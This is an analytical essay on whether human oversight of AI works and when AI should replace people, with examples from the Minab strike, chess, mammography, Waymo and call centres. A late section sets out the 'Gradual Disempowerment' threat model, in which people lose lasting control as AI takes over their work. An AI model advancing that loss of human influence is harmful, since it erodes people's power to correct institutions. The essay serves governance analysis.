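The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when a complex system fails, although they had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, but here the person is harmed and the system's reputation survives. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. Much of the public discussion was about the pilots' mistakes, although years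 of automation had given them little practice in flying by hand at high altitude.

The hiring manager with 400 interviews to watch by tomorrow is in a similar position. If the system treats an applicant unfairly, her employer can point out that she had the final decision.

Elish's argument doesn't require anyone to excuse an operator who had real control and neglected to use it, though some may object that talk of crumple zones could excuse operators who are at fault. The six conditions help distinguish operators who had real control from those who didn't. For example, a manager who didn't bother to listen to the interview deserves blame if they had the time, the warning and the authority, but not if they lacked the time.

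Baum and colleagues reply differently, because they think whoever sets an agent to work must answer for the result, even if they are not at fault. They distinguish four kinds of failure, which are roughly bad rules (specification), good rules built into the system badly (translation), rules that the agent breaks (compliance) and reviews that miss the problem (inspection). Each points to a different person or organisation. In the hiring example, the executives who bought the system and set the timetable would have much more to answer for than the manager.

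This works less well if those executives tell a junior employee to set up the agent and sign for it, because she would then have to answer for precautions she had no real chance to take. Baum and colleagues say that a person must hold the role in practice, not just on paper, but an employer has an interest in making the two hard to tell apart.

### Can oversight rules make things worse?

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee those algorithms. He argued in 2022 that people mostly can't do what these policies expect, and that the policies therefore give false reassurance and make flawed systems look legitimate.

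Suppose officials working alone wrongly refuse 50 of every 1,000 benefit claims, and an algorithm would wrongly refuse 80. If an overseer corrects 20 of the algorithm's mistakes, 60 wrong refusals remain, which is fewer than the algorithm would make alone. But if the government adopted the algorithm only because a person would oversee it, the fair comparison is with the officials' 50, and the oversight rule has led to ten more wrong refusals.

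The evidence on missed errors, such as the dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers approved, supports the first half of Green's argument. The second half depends on how often a promise of oversight leads an organisation to adopt a system it would otherwise have rejected, and that is hard to measure. If the government would have used the algorithm anyway, removing the overseer would raise the number of wrong refusals from 60 to 80.

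Defenders of oversight can also reply that Green has identified bad rules, and that better ones could require proof that oversight works. Green proposes that agencies justify using an algorithm, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and submit both to public review before they start. An agency could gather some of that evidence by adding wrong refusals to the cases its overseers review and counting how many they catch. Requiring such proof answers much of his criticism, but some systems should fail the test, and an agency that has already paid for a system may be reluctant to test it.

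### Military targeting

The AI Act doesn't apply to the hardest case, military targeting, because it exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes (European Commission, *Scope and objectives*). After the United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, American forces used the Maven Smart System, which Palantir built to combine satellite images, drone video and other intelligence and recommend targets and weapons. According to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026), the system used Anthropic's Claude to rank targets and draft legal justifications for strikes. It helped the United States hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

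That is an average of one target every 86 seconds or less, but the average doesn't show how long anyone spent reviewing a target. A single team reviewing 1,000 targets that day would have had 86 seconds for each, while 100 teams splitting them would have had 2.4 hours for each. Much of the review may also have happened earlier. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that the military had compiled its list of fixed targets over decades, that lawyers scrutinised it, and that reviewers would normally have looked at the targets again 24 to 48 hours before a strike. Albergotti's sources were describing usual practice, so the article doesn't establish how carefully anyone reviewed a particular target.

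One of the first day's strikes hit a primary school in the town of Minab. A UN mission reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), while Iranian state media reported 182, most of them children. The Pentagon had not published its investigation by late October, so most of what follows comes from officials who spoke to reporters.

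They broadly agree that the intelligence was out of date. The building had once been part of a naval compound, but walls had separated it from the base for about a decade. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that an analyst noted changes at the site in 2019, using a tool that was not linked to the official target database. People reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated the database. An optional check on the accuracy of the intelligence was also available, but it is unclear whether anyone asked for it.

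The most serious allegation, reported by CNN's Cohen in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, is that senior commanders approved strikes despite warnings in databases that intelligence about possible targets was badly out of date. Two of his sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", to supply targets quickly at the start of the war.

The part AI played is still in dispute. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes. Officials familiar with the inquiry also blamed compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*. Admiral Brad Cooper, the campaign's commander, has said that people keep the final authority over what to attack and when. No published evidence shows that AI chose the school on its own. Albergotti's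 sources blame the people who maintained the target list, and he argues that AI might have caught the mistake by comparing old and new satellite images. Both sides could be partly right, since people may have introduced the error and a faster system may have left them less opportunity to find it.

If these accounts are correct, the final human decision did little to protect the school because other conditions were missing. The commanders had the authority to refuse the target, but a failure of coordination kept the analyst's note from reaching them, so they didn't know the building was a school. They did know that some of their intelligence was old, but reportedly weren't willing to wait for someone to check it.

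A junior analyst who failed to update a database could easily become a moral crumple zone here. Senior commanders who ignored a warning could not, because they had a real chance to act on it. People can also blame the machine, and saying "the AI chose the target" would then protect those commanders. Saying "a human made the final call" could equally protect the people who designed the process and set its pace. *Keeping an Eye on AI* notes that some scholars also question whether human oversight can make autonomous weapons ethically defensible at all. That is partly a question about who has the standing to decide.

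Stewardship should have continued after the strike. Cohen reports that by early July, military leaders had not ordered the full intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike, and that only a handful of officers could see what investigators had learned from interviews. A US official told him that an independent investigation was meant to replace that review. But American forces hit more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war, according to White House figures in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Commanders still choosing targets could have used those findings from the interviews while the investigation went on.

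Human Rights Watch (2026) says that American forces had improved their checks in recent years, for example by consulting several intelligence sources and confirming that a target was lawful before approving it. A steward could make such checks harder to skip by setting the targeting system to hold back any target based on old intelligence until a named person had checked it again or recorded a reason for going ahead without a check. This would probably have meant fewer strikes on the first day, and commanders might argue that delay puts their own forces at risk. But they would have had to make that argument about a particular building, under their own names, before the strike.

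## When does replacing the person work better?

If overseers lack the time or judgement to catch errors, an organisation can redesign the work instead of asking them to try harder. It could give AI and people different cases, use one person instead of two, or let AI handle every case alone. Removing the person tends to work better when AI makes far fewer serious errors, when someone can measure its results afterwards, and when nobody needs a human decision for its own sake. Driverless taxis nearly meet these conditions on ordinary city streets.

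### Four ways to divide the work

| Design | Example | What people have to do | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person uses AI throughout | A driver with a car that steers itself | Stay alert and know when to overrule the AI | They stop paying attention, or overrule it when it is right |
| AI and people take different cases | A chatbot answers simple queries and staff take the rest | Set the rule for sorting cases, and handle the hard ones | A hard case looks easy and goes to the AI |
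| AI replaces one of several people | One radiologist and an AI read a scan that two radiologists used to read | Form an independent view | The remaining person copies the AI, so there is no real second opinion |
| AI alone | A driverless taxi | Test the system, monitor its results and stop it if necessary | It repeats a mistake many times before anyone notices |

When AI and people take different cases, nobody has to guess when the AI is wrong. Suppose 9,000 of a company's 10,000 invoices are routine and 1,000 are disputed. The AI gets 99% of the routine ones and 80% of the disputed ones right, and the accountant gets 95% and 92% right. Over all the invoices, the AI alone would be right 97.1% of the time and the accountant 94.7%. If the AI takes the routine invoices and she takes the disputed ones, 98.3% come out right. The gain over using AI alone is

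q × (h − a)

where q is the share of cases that go to the person, h is the person's accuracy on those cases and a is the AI's. Here it is 0.1 × (0.92 − 0.80), or 120 more correct invoices, although she is the less accurate of the two overall.

The gain depends on how well the rule sorts invoices, and falls to about 60 if the rule recognises only half of the disputed ones. The gain disappears once the AI reaches 92% on disputed invoices. The accountant also no longer does the routine work through which people usually learn to handle disputes.

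### How people's contribution to chess shrank

Chess has one of the longest records of people working with machines that came to outplay them. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. A year later, Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in a match where both players could use a computer. He called this format "Advanced Chess", in a passage quoted in *On the rapid proliferation of powerful chess software* (2010). They drew 3–3, though Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier. The computers seem to have cancelled out much of his advantage in calculating moves.

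People still added a lot to chess computers in 2005. In a "freestyle" tournament that year, which allowed any mixture of people and computers, the mixed teams beat even the strongest computers playing alone, according to Kasparov's account in *Passages to Ponder, Chess Edition* (2010). The winners were two American amateurs skilled at using three ordinary computers together. In the same year, Arno Nickel, a leading player of correspondence chess, where players can have days for each move, used an ordinary PC to beat the supercomputer Hydra 2.5–0.5. According to a forum post in *What is the longest game ever played in Correspondence in ICCF Championship?*, Hydra would have won every game against the PC's software alone. If so, this was synergy, because Nickel and his PC together beat a machine stronger than either of them.

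*What are humans still good for?* (2013) reports that some commentators thought people no longer helped computers in chess games with 90 minutes for each player, but still did when they had a day per move. Business Insider's *Humans Are On The Verge Of Losing One Of Their Last Big Advantages Over Computers* describes research by the computer scientist Kenneth Regan, who found that computers alone were overtaking teams of people and computers. Regan used a chess program to judge the quality of moves, which might have favoured moves that a program would choose.

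Even correspondence players now find it hard to win. Jon Edwards recalls in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* that he won a tournament in 1996 with nine more wins than losses. He later won the 32nd world correspondence championship, in which 119 of the 136 games were draws, according to Slashdot. *Stockfish vs. Stockfish* (2023) discounts the losses of a player who withdrew and one game that a player resigned in a level position. That leaves 119 real results, of which only three had a winner, and two of those came from single-move blunders.

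Edwards told American Chess Magazine (2023) that his contribution was finding a good way to combine human reasoning with computing. With White, he chose openings that led to fixed pawn structures and long manoeuvring, even when the computer rated the position as exactly equal. As Black, he avoided his favourite defence because it risked a loss. The human's role had shrunk from choosing moves to steering the game towards positions where the opponent's computer might go wrong.

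These draws don't prove that people now add nothing. Chess may well be a draw with perfect play, which would leave a better team few chances to win. No computers played alone in the championship, so we can't tell from it how one would have done. But a person who seldom improves on the machine's moves and occasionally blunders is a liability.

### Breast screening with one radiologist fewer

In breast screening, AI has replaced the second radiologist for some scans. Two radiologists normally read each scan in Sweden. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that compared this practice with a system in which AI sorted the scans. According to the ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, 105,915 women took part, and the AI decided whether one radiologist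 or two should read each scan. The AI also helped radiologists find suspicious areas. The trial therefore combined three of the designs, since the AI sorted cases, replaced the second reader for lower-risk scans and assisted whoever was reading.

Screening with AI found 80.5% of the cancers, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, according to epocrates, a medical reference service. Both groups cleared 98.5% of women without cancer, so the AI group did not have more false alarms. Radiologists also had fewer scans to read with AI (44% fewer in earlier results from the trial).

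The 80.5% and 73.8% are measures of sensitivity, the share of cancers found at screening out of all those found at screening or before the next one:

sensitivity = D / (D + I)

D is the number of cancers found at screening, and I is the number of "interval" cancers, which appear between screenings. HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, or about 82 and 93 women. Rearranging the formula gives roughly 340 cancers found at screening with AI and 260 without it.

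The AI group therefore had about 80 more cancers found at screening but only about 11 fewer interval cancers. The women were randomly assigned to two groups of almost the same size, so both groups should have started with similar numbers of cancers. Most of the extra cancers would probably not have appeared before the next screening. Finding them early may still save lives, but some might never have caused harm, and the women who had them would have had treatment they didn't need. The difference in interval cancers was small enough to be due to chance, though the AI group had fewer of the invasive and larger ones.

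This result still supports replacing one of two people, because the new system did at least as well with much less work, but it doesn't support replacing both. No group had its scans read by AI alone, so the trial can't show whether the remaining radiologist was catching the AI's mistakes or adding errors of their own.

### Driving with and without a driver

Partial automation keeps a car in its lane and at a safe distance from the car ahead, while the driver watches the road and takes over when necessary. IIHS (2024), an American road-safety institute funded by insurers, found little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes. Nissan Rogues with a partial automation system ran into the car in front 62% less often than Rogues with no safety technology. But the difference was just as large on slow roads, where drivers have little reason to use the system. IIHS attributed at least part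 of the difference to headlights, because cars with the system were more likely to have good ones and the difference was greatest in the dark. The cars were from 2017 to 2019, so newer systems may do better.

Drivers also find it hard to keep watching. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) reports that people using Volvo's system were much more likely to check their phones or eat than when driving unassisted. The American accident investigator NTSB (2026) reported on two crashes in which Fords using a hands-free system hit stationary cars, killing three people. It recorded no braking or steering by the driver or the system just before impact, and concluded that over-reliance on the system had contributed to both crashes. The cameras meant to check that drivers were watching could not distinguish a driver looking at the road from one looking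 at a phone held in the same line of sight.

The same IIHS research did find a benefit from combining a collision warning with automatic emergency braking. Rogues with both ran into the car in front 49% less often than those without. The person drives these cars, and the software steps in during an emergency. Software doesn't get bored waiting for a rare event, so having it check the person may work better than having the person check it.

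Driverless taxis replace the driver entirely, although remote staff can advise a car that gets stuck. By June 2026, Alphabet's Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver in five American urban areas.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

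If Waymo's cars had crashed at the human rate, they would have been in about 58 crashes with a serious injury or death, but they were in about 3. Waymo chose the methods, but the crash data come from reports it must make to the federal regulator. Its human benchmark accounts for where its cars drive. For crashes with any injury, Waymo also assumes that 32% of human drivers' crashes go unreported, which may not be right for every city. It makes no such correction for serious injuries, where the difference between its cars and human drivers is largest.

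The figures leave out freeways, and Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. Deaths are also too rare for a firm comparison. The US has about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, so average driving would lead to only around three in 271 million miles.

Driverless cars make mistakes that few people would. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that Waymo's cars kept passing stopped school buses with flashing red lights, mostly after a software update meant to prevent it. Waymo says it has had no citations for this since March 2026. In November, California barred the cars from its freeways because several had driven into active construction zones, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Waymo then stopped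 using freeways across the United States.

A human driver could have prevented some of these mistakes, so people and the software are complementary in the sense defined earlier. But that driver would have to stay alert through thousands of uneventful miles, and the evidence on partial automation suggests most people can't. On city streets, the safety record supports leaving the driver out and restricting where the car can go, but it doesn't yet support leaving the driver out on freeways with roadworks.

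### What has happened in call centres?

Call centres are a good place to look for evidence of replacement because AI can already handle many of the conversations. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* reports that employment is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak and has fallen year on year for eight straight quarters. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. In middle-income countries, other office work kept growing, so a general slump is a less likely explanation.

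Few workers who leave move up. In the middle-income countries studied, only 10.8% of those who changed jobs went into technical support, customer success or software and data, where median pay rose by 7% to 13%. Half went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money. Anyone proposing to retrain people as supervisors of AI has to deal with this, since working near the new jobs doesn't seem to be enough to get one.

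Employment is still growing in the Philippines, where contact centres and related business services added about 60,000 workers in 2025, bringing the total to 1.68 million (The Straits Times, *AI was supposed to kill this industry*, 2026). Global employment could still be falling, because companies may be moving work there from more expensive countries. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune (2026) that AI makes it easier to trade labour across borders by reducing language barriers. The Philippine figure also includes business services other than call centres, and employment might have grown faster without AI.

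Some companies have replaced people and then changed their minds. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service staff. A year later, its chief executive said that concentrating on cost had lowered quality, and the company began recruiting people again. Commonwealth Bank of Australia planned to replace 45 staff, partly with a voice bot, but cancelled the job cuts in August 2025 after deciding that it still needed those workers. These reversals show that employers can overestimate an AI system, but both cases involved older systems, and replacements that work attract less news coverage.

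Estimates of how often AI automates work rather than assisting people depend on what researchers count. ETV Bharat's *'Press 1 For A Human'* (2026) cites a report by Cresta, which sells AI for customer service, that found AI resolved 9% of support conversations alone, while 76% involved both AI and a person. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that 77% of the business use it sampled through its programming interface was automation, meaning that the customer handed over a task with little further involvement. Use of its chat app was split about evenly between handing over tasks and working on them with the AI. Anthropic's categories describe how people use a model, so they don't measure whether anyone lost a job.

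AI may affect young workers' employment first. According to The Straits Times, a Stanford study of American payroll records up to June 2026 found that employment among people aged 22 to 25 grew less in occupations exposed to AI than in others, mainly because employers hired fewer people in that age group. The researchers do not claim that AI caused this. Yale's Budget Lab found no clear relationship between AI use and overall employment in the United States. Both findings could be true, since a fall in entry-level hiring in a few occupations would barely affect the national total.

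### Will employers choose augmentation?

The Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson argued in *The Turing Trap* (2022) that companies, engineers and governments put too much effort into machines that imitate people. A machine that can do a worker's job weakens the worker's bargaining power, while one that helps the worker do something new keeps the worker necessary and able to claim a share of the gains. The trap is that people who lose their economic power may also lose the political power to change course. He also argued that imitation limits progress. If someone had automated every job in ancient Greece, the Greeks would have had plenty of pottery and tunics but nothing like modern living standards.

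However, augmentation doesn't guarantee anyone's job. The Straits Times cites a 2025 study in which AI assistance helped customer support staff resolve 15% more issues an hour. If the number of issues stays the same, the company needs about 13% fewer hours of work (1/1.15 is about 87%), even though AI is assisting the staff rather than replacing them. Employment stays the same only if lower costs or better service bring in 15% more work.

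Competition can also push employers towards automation even when people do better work. An employer that cares only about profit keeps the person when

e × L > w − k

where e is the extra share of cases that AI gets wrong, L is what each of those mistakes costs the company, w is the cost of having a person handle a case and k is the cost of AI. *Where will call center workers go* puts a call at $2 to $10 with a person and pennies with AI. If AI fails on 5% more calls, the person is worth keeping only when each failure costs the company more than about $40 to $200. A company that keeps its staff anyway may lose business to a cheaper rival.

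This argument is weaker where customers will pay to deal with a person. ETV Bharat cites a HubSpot and SurveyMonkey survey in which 82% of consumers preferred human support. But people may say this and still choose the cheaper company, and ETV Bharat reports that companies are keeping their chatbots despite the complaints. Competition can also lead to too much automation, because L doesn't include harm to customers, such as an hour lost arguing with a chatbot.

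Others think the choice will take much longer than the technology. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly but argue that people and organisations will set the pace of change. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compared AI to electricity and the internet, which also transformed society. The breast screening trial supports their view, since it took nearly five years from enrolling its first women in April 2021 to publishing its full results in January 2026.

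They don't conclude that institutions should keep people in every job. They criticise resistance to driverless cars that are safer than human drivers, and want faster ways of testing new drugs. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable results and its performance on open-ended ones. In their test, expert reviewers firmly rejected research papers that leading AI agents had written.

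The pace of replacement can differ a lot between industries. A hospital needs trials, approval and patients' trust before it changes how it reads scans, while a company can put a chatbot in its call centre within months and remove it if customers leave. Institutions are therefore more likely to slow replacement where law and professional rules already protect people than in ordinary commercial work.

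### Would people lose their influence?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that the total effect of replacing people with AI could be harmful even if each replacement works well on its own terms. Governments need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and obey the law, and companies need workers and customers. This dependence gives people influence beyond their votes, because they can strike, resign, refuse an order or spend their money elsewhere. As AI takes over more of this work, governments and companies have less reason to respond to what people want.

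The losses can also reinforce each other. A company that no longer needs many workers has more money to spend on lobbying, and its former workers have less. A government that gets most of its revenue from a few AI companies may care more about what those companies want than about what voters want. Kulveit and colleagues think people could eventually lose control over their future permanently, even if no AI system tried to seize power.

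For example, a government that wants to refuse far more asylum claims has to persuade, pressure or replace hundreds of immigration judges, some of whom will resist or resign in public. If an AI system made the decisions, the government could change an instruction overnight. That would remove the judges' resistance, but it would also make it easier to fix the huge inconsistencies between their decisions.

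Critics of the larger argument have good replies. Most pensioners don't work, yet they have a lot of influence in many democracies, which suggests that voting rights can protect people the economy doesn't need. But pensioners are a minority who used to work and whose children still do, so they may not be a good guide to a society where hardly anyone works. Critics also point out that AI could increase people's influence, for example by helping a tenant understand a contract or challenge an official decision. This depends on ordinary people having access to capable systems that serve their users rather than the company that made them.

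If Kapoor and colleagues are right about the pace of change, people would also have time to notice a loss of influence and respond. But slow change can still be hard to reverse if each step weakens people's ability to object to the next. Nobody has yet measured whether AI has reduced people's influence over institutions, and the more extreme predictions concern AI systems that could do nearly all human work.

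The argument's most useful point is that no single employer has a reason to consider its own effect on the balance of power between people and institutions. A bank that replaces its call centre hardly changes that balance, but thousands of organisations doing the same might. The argument is a reason to keep people such as judges and soldiers, whose refusal can stop something serious, even if AI makes somewhat fewer mistakes. It doesn't justify keeping reviewers who approve everything.

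### Is collaboration a lasting arrangement or a stage?

*Gwern about centaurs* (avturchin, 2018) summarises the writer Gwern's view that no useful combination of person and machine would last more than ten years before the person became a liability. A commenter replied that one can't generalise from games with limited options and complete information to everything people do. Gwern answered that Kasparov and others had been happy to generalise from chess when it seemed to show that people and machines worked best together.

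Both are partly right. In chess, the partnership between people and computers lasted about 15 years at ordinary speeds and longer in correspondence games, but chess has fixed rules, a board both sides can see in full and a goal nobody disputes. Whether the partnership also ends in other work depends on why the person is useful.

If the person is useful because of a skill the AI lacks, the partnership is likely to be temporary. Margondai and colleagues cited puzzles from the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2 as an example of lasting human advantage, because leading AI systems had scored under 5% in 2025. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize, which runs the test. Margondai and colleagues also cited a comparison in which AI agents did about four times as well as human experts when both had two hours for a research task, but only half as well when both had 32 hours.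 Agents can now work for much longer, so the human advantage on long tasks may have shrunk too. AI is further from matching people at physical work. Margondai and colleagues cite the 2026 AI Index, which reports that robots succeeded at only 12% of real household tasks.

If the person is useful because they know something the AI doesn't, the partnership lasts only as long as the AI can't get that information. A company could record the promises its managers make over the phone and give the AI access to them, but some knowledge is too private, too recent or too hard to put into words for this to be practical.

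If the person is useful because their wishes or consent matter, better AI can't replace them. A patient choosing between a longer life and a less painful one is expressing a preference, not making a prediction that a machine could make more accurately. As with standing, this is a lasting reason for people to set the goals and rules, but not to review every case.

Collaboration on individual cases is therefore most likely to be temporary in work with stable goals, many similar cases and results that someone can check, such as routine accounting and much of customer service. Directing and stewarding the AI should last longer, because someone still has to decide what the work is for and answer for its effects.

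An employer can test whether the person is still useful by letting AI handle a random sample of low-risk cases alone, having the human-AI team handle another sample, and comparing the results every few months. The answer may differ between parts of the same job, and it may change in either direction, as it did when Waymo went back to city streets.
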